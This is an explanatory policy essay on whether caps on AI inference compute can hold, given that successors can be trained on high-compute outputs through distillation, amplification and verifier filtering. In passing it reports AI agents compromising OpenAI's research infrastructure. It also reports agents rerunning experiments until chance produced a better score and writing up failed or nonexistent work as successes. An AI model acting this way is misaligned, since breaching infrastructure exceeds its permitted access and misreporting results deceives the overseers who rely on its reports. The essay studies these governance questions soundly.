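# Training successor models on the outputs of high-compute inference, and whether limits on inference can hold

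## How inference compute, limits on it and model training fit together

An inference limit, or throttle, caps the computing that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may use during inference, which means while it is running rather than being trained. Current models solve harder problems when they can reason at length, so a company could in principle hold a strong model at a weaker level by limiting how much it reasons. Suppose a company does this with an AI that works as a researcher. It gives each task enough computing for useful code and routine analysis but, it hopes, too little for anything dangerous. The company then uses the AI's code, data and solved problems to build the next model, which may manage on the small budget what the first model could manage only on a large one. If this happens generation after generation, capability rises even though the budget stays the same. Whether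 it does happen, and how fast, depends on how training and inference affect each other.

### Weights, training and inference

The core of a language model is its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how strongly each node in a network affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training (pretraining) takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, increasingly with synthetic (computer-generated) data.

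After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model produces its answer as a string of tokens (roughly, word fragments), and each token takes more computation in a larger model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before the answer. Longer traces take more computation and, on problems where methodical work helps, tend to end in better answers. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that extra computation for search or checking during inference typically leaves no lasting change in the model. The next question starts from the same weights, so the extra computation has to be repeated to get the same benefit.

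Several techniques preserve the gain from inference compute by training models on the outputs of inference. Many of them rely on a verifier, a procedure that checks an output, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a proof.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually but not always larger. Rodriguez (2026), in *From Thinking Longer to Learning Better*, describes a model that writes sixteen candidate answers and takes a majority vote. The sampling and voting together act as a better model that uses more compute, and training can try to make the original model match it. The teacher here is "the same network, given more time to think". In a real case from *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen copy of a model reasons in full while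 the student learns to give the same answers from only the opening part of the reasoning. Using a model as its own teacher complicates a claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher. The claim is sound when the teacher is a finished model using its ordinary amount of inference compute, but less obviously so when the teacher is the best model in the world using a hundred times its ordinary amount.

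In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs, usually after some selection of the good ones. The selection matters most, because without it the model also trains on its confident mistakes. Niu and colleagues list this failure as confirmation bias, and it can completely reverse the gains from self-training.

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt problems and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DARTS* (2026), a paper on speeding up this process, divides it into two alternating phases. In the first, the model writes attempts at a batch of problems and verifiers score them. In the second, an update changes the weights based on the scores, and the changed model then writes the next batch. Because the attempts have to come from the current weights, a company cannot prepare them once and reuse them. It normally discards them after each update, as *Reinforcement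 Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes, and only the weights remain at the end. Reinforcement learning therefore already turns inference into weights, and it is part of the ordinary training of every reasoning model.

### Where companies spend inference

The most visible use of inference compute is serving customers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a GPT-4-class model trains on roughly 10^13 tokens and uses about 1,000 tokens per answer. Model size cancels out of the comparison because it affects the compute needed for each token in both training and serving. By this estimate, serving overtakes pretraining once customers have asked ten billion questions, and Ord understood that commercial frontier systems usually reach that number.

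Companies also run models for their own research and to generate synthetic data. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the tenth who used the most were using more than $7,000. The research organisation got 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that this coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs which produce released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Nobody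 outside the companies knows how much of that remainder was inference, but a simple split into "training" and "inference" leaves out most of this activity.

Reinforcement learning also uses inference, because the model has to generate attempts to learn from. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating attempts took 49% of the time of an average training step, and 58% when the reasoning was long. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it took 70% of the computing resources for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. The same software generates these attempts and serves customers. A regulator who metered tokens would therefore detect this use, but one who defined inference as answering customers would miss it.

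A limit on one of these uses need not affect the others, as events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed. In July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI kept serving its models, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold.

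On August 7 OpenAI put tighter security rules on one model, Astra. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. The rules were security measures on particular workloads and weren't meant to cap capability, so the episode is weak evidence about how well a determined limit would hold. It is good evidence that a developer can easily restrict one use of computing without restricting the others, and that it will move the freed computing to another use.

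Inference that counts as serving customers can also contribute to training later. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to outside customers. The group concedes that a company could have an outside firm generate training data or reinforcement learning attempts and send them back, or could train on the logs of its customers' sessions.

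### A cap per task and a cap on the total

A limit on inference can apply to each task or to the total. A per-task cap restricts how much compute goes into any one task, similar to the low, medium and high effort settings that many reasoning models already offer. A total cap restricts how much inference a company or system performs over a period such as a day or a year, however it divides that inference among tasks.

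Each type of limit prevents workarounds that the other allows. If the only cap is per task, a company can run the same problem a thousand times and use a verifier to pick the best answer, or split a long problem into short ones. It is uncertain how much a company would gain this way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the gains from lengthening a single run shrink and eventually stop, but its analysis leaves out repeated sampling and filtering.

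If a cap applies only to a company's total inference compute, the company can use all of it on one problem. A cap high enough to serve a hundred million customers therefore puts practically no limit on a single task. Ord calculates in the Forethought essay that a developer with a single question to answer could let the model generate trillions of tokens before the compute used became noticeable in its overall computing budget.

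A rate limit caps the number of operations a system can perform per second. The essay Keep the Future Human combines one with a hard cap on training, and its appendix gives an example with limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running the system. At that rate, a system performs 10^27 operations in about 116 days. A rate limit therefore slows the production of outputs but doesn't end it, which matters if the outputs accumulate as training data.

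### Paying once for costly reasoning

A company can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that inference is a cost per use, so serving more customers doesn't dilute it. Amortization turns some of this per-use cost into a training cost, because the company pays for expensive reasoning once, trains a model on the result and gets cheap answers afterwards.

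An invented example gives the arithmetic. A model's short answer costs 1 unit of computing, and its long and better answer costs 100. The company spends 1,000,000 units on making training examples (10,000 long answers, if it discards none) and another 500,000 on training a student. Suppose the student then matches the long answers at 1 unit each. The cost of answering *n* questions is:

- with long answers, 100*n*
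- with the student, 1,500,000 + *n*

The two are equal when *n* = 1,500,000 / 99, which is about 15,200 questions. Every question after that saves 99 units.

A perfect match is a generous assumption. If the student matched the long answers on only half of the questions, and a free check sent the failures on for a long answer, the average question would use 51 units and the company would break even after about 30,600 questions. The difference hardly matters for a service with millions of customers, but it could decide whether training the student is worthwhile for a narrow research tool that handles a few thousand questions a year.

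A limit of 10 units per task on everything the company serves would forbid the long answers but allow the student's, which are by assumption just as good. The limit would have prevented this only if it had also applied when the company made its 10,000 training examples at 100 units each. Whether it applies to those million units depends on whether the accounting rules count them as inference or as training. The appendix to Keep the Future Human counts such computing as training. Under its rules, a fine-tuned model's total includes the computing that prepared its data, and a distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher.

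### Ord's rule of thumb

To compare a limit on inference with a limit on training, one needs some exchange rate between the two. Ord offered one in the Forethought essay of February 2025:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The left-hand side expresses a model's capability as the pretraining compute that would give about the same capability without the extra inference. Ten times the inference adds 0.7, which is like having 5 times the pretraining compute. A hundred times adds 1.4, or about 25 times the pretraining compute. Ord's own illustration was a model trained with 10^24 operations which, with 10,000 times the inference, performs like one trained with 10^27. (Strictly, the formula gives 10^26.8.)

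The rule is rough. Ord drew on two earlier studies, one about board games and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, that put the factor between 0.5 and 1. Across that range, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to a tenfold to hundredfold increase in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Villalobos and Atkinson's warning that techniques and domains vary too much for precise general numbers.

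Later estimates are similar. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, equated 1,000 times the inference with 100 times the training, a factor of 0.67. Ruiloba Portilla compared public benchmark results and concluded that cutting training by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 0.71. However, the token counts behind that figure suggest a slightly higher factor, 0.86. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed 111,300, a ratio of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

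The benefit of extra inference also varies widely between tasks, which a single factor cannot show. Ord expected it to help most on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming. Ruiloba Portilla found that, of two open models released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much as the smaller from additional tokens on a scientific coding test, but the smaller gained more on another test. Performance levels off beyond some number of tokens, and the formula does not include this ceiling.

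Later sections use the rule for illustration only. For instance, it can be applied in reverse to give a rough estimate of a limit's effect, though Ord was writing about scaling up, so this reading goes beyond the essay. Cutting inference a hundredfold is equivalent to cutting pretraining compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude. A successor under the same limit would therefore need gains equivalent to about 25 times the pretraining compute to match its predecessor without the limit.

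## The case that limiting inference does not cap capability for long

A successor could get the gains it needs to make up for an inference limit from the limited model itself. The case against relying on such limits rests on this possibility, and it has five premises:

1. A model's costly runs produce better outputs than its cheap runs.
2. A company can keep those outputs after the runs end.
3. Training a model on them improves its weights.
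4. A model with better weights can do more within the same limit.
5. The company can repeat the process with the better model.

If all five hold, a limit keeps capability down only until the next round of training. Nobody has to break the limit or find an exemption in it, because a high-compute run can be one that uses everything the limit allows, and a low-compute run one that uses a small part of it. If the company may exceed the limit while making training data, the process goes faster.

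Limits on inference are mostly hypothetical. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the inference stage, compared existing rules that use compute thresholds and found that all of them attach duties only to training compute. The ideas in the five premises come from people who were asking how to build a safe AI or how fast AI would progress, so applying their work to inference limits goes beyond what they wrote.

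### Amplification and distillation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the basic process years before reasoning models existed. In *Capability amplification*, he starts from a policy, meaning anything that maps inputs to outputs, and asks how to use it to build a strictly better one. The better policy may be very inefficient, and he expected it to take "a huge amount of computation and time".

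*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes how to train a system to give better answers without using more compute for each one. Someone calls a question-answering system many times, first to break a hard question into pieces and then to answer each piece, and gets a better answer than one call would give. They then train the system to produce that better answer in a single call. Calling the improved system many times gives still better answers, which they can use for further training. Christiano presented AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as a proof of concept because it learned to choose directly the moves it would otherwise have found through a long search.

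Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, developed this into a training method for tasks too complicated for a human to judge. It was a safety proposal, and Christiano hoped that a model with good intentions would keep them while it thought for longer, so that repeating the process would produce a model that was both capable and safe. But the method works by making a low-compute run as good as a high-compute one, and a limit on inference caps capability only while low-compute runs stay worse.

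In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is "to generate training data for the next model" rather than to serve customers (quoted in Willison 2025). Gwern suggested that when o1 reaches the right answer to a problem, OpenAI can cut the dead ends from the transcript and train o3 on the rest. Gwern was guessing at OpenAI's strategy from outside the company. But a model trained only on the useful steps may need far fewer tokens to reach the same answer, so a limit on inference may constrain it less.

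Ord's Forethought essay, published the following month, distinguished extra inference at deployment from extra inference during training, which can improve the model itself. Ord sketched how such training might work, starting with GPT-4o. The developer would have the model reason at length over a vast number of calls, train a new model to give the final answers without the hidden reasoning, and then repeat both steps. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs.

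Ord thought this a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models improves the next. He also noted that it could fail if the gains levelled off quickly, if each new model had to be much larger to absorb them, or if the engineering took years. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another version of his essay, is more cautious about whether inference at deployment undermines training thresholds, but its abstract describes the route to recursive self-improvement in the same words.

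*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which training models on the outputs of high-compute inference helps drive AI progress at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. By March three data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and another two are updating the weights. Thousands of copies also work as researchers, and one of their breakthroughs is a more efficient way to learn from the results of high-effort work, which the scenario identifies as iterated distillation and amplification. The resulting model, Agent-3, is a fast and cheap superhuman coder.

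Early versions of the process had worked for years on mathematics and coding problems with clear answers. The scenario depends on models becoming good enough at judging more subjective work to extend it to many other tasks. It doesn't test the effect of an inference limit, because OpenBrain faces none. It is also a forecast, and in July 2025 its authors pushed back their median estimate for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

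### A fixed limit over several rounds

Ord's rule of thumb can illustrate the five premises with numbers. Suppose a model is pretrained with 10^25 operations, and a limit lets it use 100 times its basic amount of inference on each task. Pretraining contributes 25 orders of magnitude and the extra inference contributes 2, which are weighted by 0.7, so the total is 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 26.4.

The company now runs the model at its limit on many tasks and trains on the outputs. Suppose each round of training moves half of the 1.4 gain into the weights.

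| | Weights alone | Added by inference at the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.0 | 1.4 | 26.4 |
| After one round | 25.7 | 1.4 | 27.1 |
| After two rounds | 26.4 | 1.4 | 27.8 |

After two rounds, the model with its basic amount of inference is as capable as the original was at the inference limit. At that same limit, the new model performs like one with 25 times the original's effective pretraining compute.

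Assuming that half of the gain goes into the weights keeps the arithmetic simple. If only a tenth did, the same rise would take ten rounds. If the limit covered customers but not the making of training data, the company could use 10,000 times the basic inference to make that data. The gain available to train on would then be 2.8, and a single round that put half of it into the weights would bring the served model to 27.8.

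A less obvious assumption is that inference keeps adding 1.4 after each round. Training might instead move part of that gain into the weights without raising the total. The table's figure for the weights would rise to 25.7, extra reasoning would then add only 0.7, and the total would stay at 26.4. The model would need less inference to reach the same capability, but its maximum capability would not increase. Capability rises only if long reasoning produces something in each round that the weights haven't already absorbed.

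Formulas of this kind can't show which of these happens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also proposes estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, a measure it calls imperfect. The sum estimates a model's capability for given amounts of each, but doesn't describe what happens when a company uses the outputs of inference to train the next model.

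*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a more exact, mathematical form of the fourth premise. Its method has a model make several attempts at a problem, each refining the last, then trains the model to reach the later answers in fewer attempts, without an answer key. In theory, after *n* perfect rounds of training, the model's *k*-th attempt is as good as the original model's (*n* + 1)*k*-th. Under a limit of ten attempts, the model would achieve after one round what used to take 20 attempts, and after nine rounds what used to take 100.

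The theorem also suggests slower progress than the table. If every attempt uses about the same amount of inference, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds one order of magnitude of inference, which counts as 0.7 by Ord's rule. The total rises that much in one round in the table, but takes nine rounds under the theorem, and another 0.7 would take 90 more. In the paper's accelerated variant, the expected gain in attempts grows with the square of the number of rounds, but progress still slows when measured in orders of magnitude. The theorem is about reaching the original model's later refinements sooner, so it gives no reason to expect progress beyond the point where those refinements stop helping. Reaching that point would still defeat a limit meant to keep the model from getting that far.

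*Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) measured a much more modest gain. It studies looped models, which pass a problem repeatedly through the same block of the network and can stop early. The early passes were trained to match the final-pass output of a frozen copy of the original model, and the rule for when to stop was also adjusted. On language models, the average number of passes fell by 18.7% while mean accuracy held steady, so a fixed budget would cover about 23% more problems. This supports the fourth premise, but the gain is small and comes from only one round.

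### Why a per-task cap is weak where a verifier exists

Suppose a per-task cap holds each run to a level at which the model solves a hard programming problem only 2% of the time. That looks safe if a user gets one run. But a company can make 200 independent runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

A test suite identifies the working program, which gives the company a checked solution to train on even though every run stayed under the cap. A successor trained on many such solutions may then solve similar problems in far more than 2% of single runs.

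Repeated sampling finds many answers that single runs miss. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) examined 186 geometry problems on which a model's single output was wrong, and found the correct answer among 16 samples for 79% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved at least once kept growing with the number of samples, roughly as a power law, across mathematics, code and formal proofs.

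However, the 98% figure is optimistic when the chance of success varies between problems. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives each problem its own chance. If the model has a 4% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 2%. But 200 runs would solve only about half of the problems, and more runs would hardly help.

The company also has to know which answer is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra samples can make a good candidate more likely to appear without making it easier to recognise. In the geometry study, one selection method achieved 29% of the possible improvement over a majority vote on one set of hard problems and 13% on another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that few domains have a fully reliable check. A proof assistant can certify a proof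 and an answer key can confirm a number, but a wrong program can pass a limited set of tests.

Even a small error rate in the verifier can spoil the training data when successes are rare. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are correct as

*r* = *pβ* / (*pβ* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

where *p* is the chance that a run succeeds, *β* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and *α* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The formula assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of how the model produced the answer. In the example *p* is 0.02. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, *r* is about 67%, and 200 runs yield on average four correct solutions and two wrong ones. If it accepts 5% of the wrong ones, *r* falls to 29%, with ten wrong solutions to the same four correct. A company can tolerate some wrong examples in training,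 but the harder the problems, the stricter its verifier has to be.

A per-task cap is weakest in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks are most common. AI researchers also need both skills. All 200 runs would at least count toward a cap on total inference.

### How outputs reach a successor

Inference can most directly improve a successor model by producing text for it to learn from, such as solved problems and edited reasoning traces. Niu and colleagues call this training-time amortization. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that update a model while it is in use. Some make lasting memories from reasoning traces that a system would normally discard, and others give the model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into its weights. The survey found 87 papers on updating models this way and concluded that the distinction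 between inference and training is disappearing. This makes it harder to apply a rule that limits one and exempts the other.

Inference can also improve training text outside mathematics and code. Ord suggested that a company could generate many essays, put them through several rounds of editing and keep only the best. It could also have a model assess human-written documents and discard the poor ones. The successor might then train only on human-written text and still benefit from the earlier model's inference, which was used to select that text.

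A model can also improve its successor by writing code. If it writes a better training algorithm, or a program that makes the chips run more efficiently, the company can use that code to train the successor without adding it to the training data. The successor then gets more out of the same amount of computing. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's internal repositories, according to a summary from Fudan University, although that share doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to progress.

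A model can also write practice tasks and the graders that score attempts at them. One high-compute run that produces a good grader could support millions of low-compute attempts during reinforcement learning. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its automated coders to build training environments for skills that Agent-3 lacks, such as judging which research to pursue. If AI-written graders become reliable, they would extend repeated sampling to tasks that have no verifier now, but otherwise the successor will learn to meet flawed grading criteria.

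### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Ord warned in the Forethought essay that inference during training could let a company greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Such inference would count towards the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight of models above the threshold only once the company deploys them. Until then, policymakers and the public couldn't try the improved model. Ord therefore recommended requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones.

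If a regulator enforced an inference limit by checking only a company's products, the company could keep those products within the limit while using far more inference internally to build their successor. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing indicates how much computing such a check could miss. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company's computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Some of the research share is training rather than inference, but a limit that applied only to serving customers would miss all of it.

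Outsiders now have somewhat more access than when Ord wrote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the public can't see inside AI companies, and reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The evaluation organisation METR has also examined how much AI is speeding up research there. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

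However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The redacted details may be the ones needed to tell whether outputs from one model were raising the capability of the next.

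Publishing a measure doesn't help if it leaves out the relevant stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would miss any capability added by reinforcement learning, much as a limit on inference served to users would miss the inference used in training.

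### The premises most open to doubt

The second premise is hard to dispute, because storing text and code is cheap. The fourth is nearly true by definition if "better weights" means a model that does more with the same amount of compute.

The first premise can fail if the limit is tight enough. Repeated sampling turns a 2% chance of success into a near certainty, but it doesn't help when the chance is zero. If a model never produces a useful result within its limit, the company has nothing to keep, unless it can break the problem into parts that the model can solve.

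The third premise is well supported where a reliable verifier exists and much less certain elsewhere. Outside mathematics and programming, a company may be unable to tell outputs that are better from those that another model merely rates as better.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, because one round of training would raise capability under the limit only once, and the limit would become ineffective in the long run only if the gains repeated. Anthropic's position in 2026, as quoted in Scientific American, was that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

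The pace of recent progress doesn't show whether limiting inference would cap capability for long. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The acceleration could come from companies training new models on the outputs of earlier ones, or from newer models reasoning for longer on each task. An inference limit would take away the gain from longer reasoning.

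Even if all five premises hold, the speed of each round matters. A limit that lasts two years before a successor overcomes it is much more useful than one that lasts two months, especially if regulators can lower the limit in the meantime.

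## The case that a limit on inference still slows and bounds progress

Even if successor models eventually overcome a limit on inference, the limit may still weaken or delay each of them. The work that supports this case is mostly about how fast AI can improve, what inference costs, or how to slow the whole field. None of it was written to defend a limit on inference, so applying its broader arguments to one is an extrapolation.

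### Runs that never happen

If a cap on inference covers every use of a model, including research agents, training data generation and the attempts in reinforcement learning, a company can't train a successor on outputs that took more compute than the cap allows, so the successor learns from weaker material.

We can use Ord's rule to roughly estimate the slowdown. In the earlier example, a cap of 100 times the basic inference let one round of training raise the weights from 25.0 to 25.7. With a cap of 10 times, there would be half as much improvement to pass on, so one round would reach 25.35 and it would take two to reach 25.7. Cutting inference by 90% would therefore halve the pace, which is a real slowdown but less than proportional to the cut.

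A cap on inference may also limit how much a model can improve in each round of training. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that each newly trained network in AlphaGo Zero was not quite as good as the previous network with search. If language models behave the same way, a student without its own inference allowance can't outperform its teacher working under the cap. Performance can still rise from round to round under a fixed cap, because each student can also use its own allowance. Ord was explaining how the method produces improvement and didn't discuss capping the teacher.

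A capped company could also train on the outputs of an uncapped competitor's model. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of the largest models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this illicitly. The argument therefore holds only if the cap covers every leading developer.

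### The price of good data

A company has to run high-compute inference before it can train on the outputs, and it needs a lot of them. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days, running its network thousands of times in each search. Transformer cites guesses that today's AI companies use about 20% of their compute to generate data. If that is right, a company with a fixed supply of compute could generate at most five times as much data as it does now, and only if it stopped using compute for anything else, including serving customers.

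A company also can't count on overcoming the limit by buying more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Taking all of it would have given OpenAI seven to ten times as much. By Ord's rule, that increase adds at most 0.7 if it all goes into longer reasoning. World supply is growing, and the top developers may capture a much larger share of it within a few years. After that, their compute would depend more directly on total chip production and could grow more slowly.

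Some current trends can't last. If the growth Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* continued for a year, coding-agent use there would be 4,096 times as large. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some top researchers' agents already cost up to $23,000 a day.

Expense slows a company with or without a legal limit, but a cap on total inference adds a constraint that money can't remove. If the cap counts operations rather than tokens, it also tightens as models grow. According to Ord's appendix, the standard way to scale up training tenfold makes the model about three times larger, so each token takes about three times the compute. By Ord's rule, a successor trained that way gains 1.0 but loses 0.35 under an unchanged cap, because it can write only about a third as many tokens per task.

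The cost argument gets weaker each year, though. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin suggested to Ord that the cost of running a given model falls by a little less than tenfold a year, which he offered as a guess. At that rate, a data set that is ten times too expensive today becomes affordable in a little over a year. Ord replied that the cost will eventually stop falling, but that nobody knows at what level. Algorithms that need fewer operations for the same answer also loosen a cap counted in operations, but cheaper chips don't.

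### Research judgement is hard to check

Much of AI research has no verifier to separate good outputs from bad ones. For example, researchers can't use a test suite to decide which question is worth a month's work or when to abandon an approach.

The Transformer article describes a disagreement over how much this matters. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects AI to learn from far less data fairly soon, since humans already do (a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice). A model that learned as efficiently could pick up new fields mostly from synthetic data, with a little human data to confirm that the learning worked.

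Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, thinks much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed suspects it would take months of recordings to begin, and that the first attempt to use them would fail. Enough obstacles like this would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

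Peter McIntyre already sees a shortage of experts. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning environments for AI companies. To train models to resist prompt-injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, it needs specialists in such attacks, and there are few to hire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also sided with the sceptics in July, expecting models to need vast records of experts at work in every field. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by November, however, he was predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or sooner.

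Even the sceptics in the article expect a delay of perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or longer, rather than a permanent barrier. They were discussing a shortage of data, though, not a limit on inference. If long reasoning could replace some of the missing human data, the two would reinforce each other, because a cap on inference would restrict the substitute.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This supports the idea that a company can pass on checkable skills to a successor model much more easily than research judgement. Their wider position is less favourable to limits. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they think slow human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than any lack of capability. They accept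 that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise relying mainly on slower capability gains to keep society safe, and they would put much more effort into making society resilient.

Part of their evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of inference per question and additional computing for experiments, and they did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and two papers are a small sample, but a second model made almost all of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

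Both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unused. A moderate cap would therefore hardly have changed these papers, and a shortage of inference doesn't explain what the agents lacked. The study is better evidence that research judgement is hard to produce than that an inference limit holds it back.

Such poor work does help the defender in another way, because it is bad training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. The best result achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Two models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups implied that they had succeeded. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) examined 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, written by nine agents. None met all the conditions that the scientists had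 set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that never happened or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A company that trained on such write-ups without having experts check them would teach its next model to write convincing reports of failed research.

How long this gap will last is uncertain. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. OpenAI reported in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The gap also gives no protection where dangerous work is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer system.

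### Delay as the goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he expects progress to seem fast even then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, and includes speed limits among five principles for legislation. Someone who shares this aim could accept an inference limit that lets some progress through, provided that it does so slowly.

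Ord's rule gives a rough estimate of how much time a limit on inference gains. The same hundredfold cut in inference is like having 25 times less pretraining compute. If effective compute, counting every source of progress, grows fivefold a year, which is the rate Ord cites for pretraining compute alone from 2020 to 2024, capped models would be two years behind uncapped ones. If it grows 25-fold a year, they would be one year behind.

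Those figures assume that the cap doesn't change the rate of progress. If it also covers the agents that do research and the runs that produce training data, progress slows and the delay grows with time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a waiting period has a modest effect because research continues with the previous model. An inference limit may have an advantage because it would slow that research too.

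A year or two of slowdown may not be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that this would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. On that view, if only American companies were limited, China would catch up before the risk became very small.

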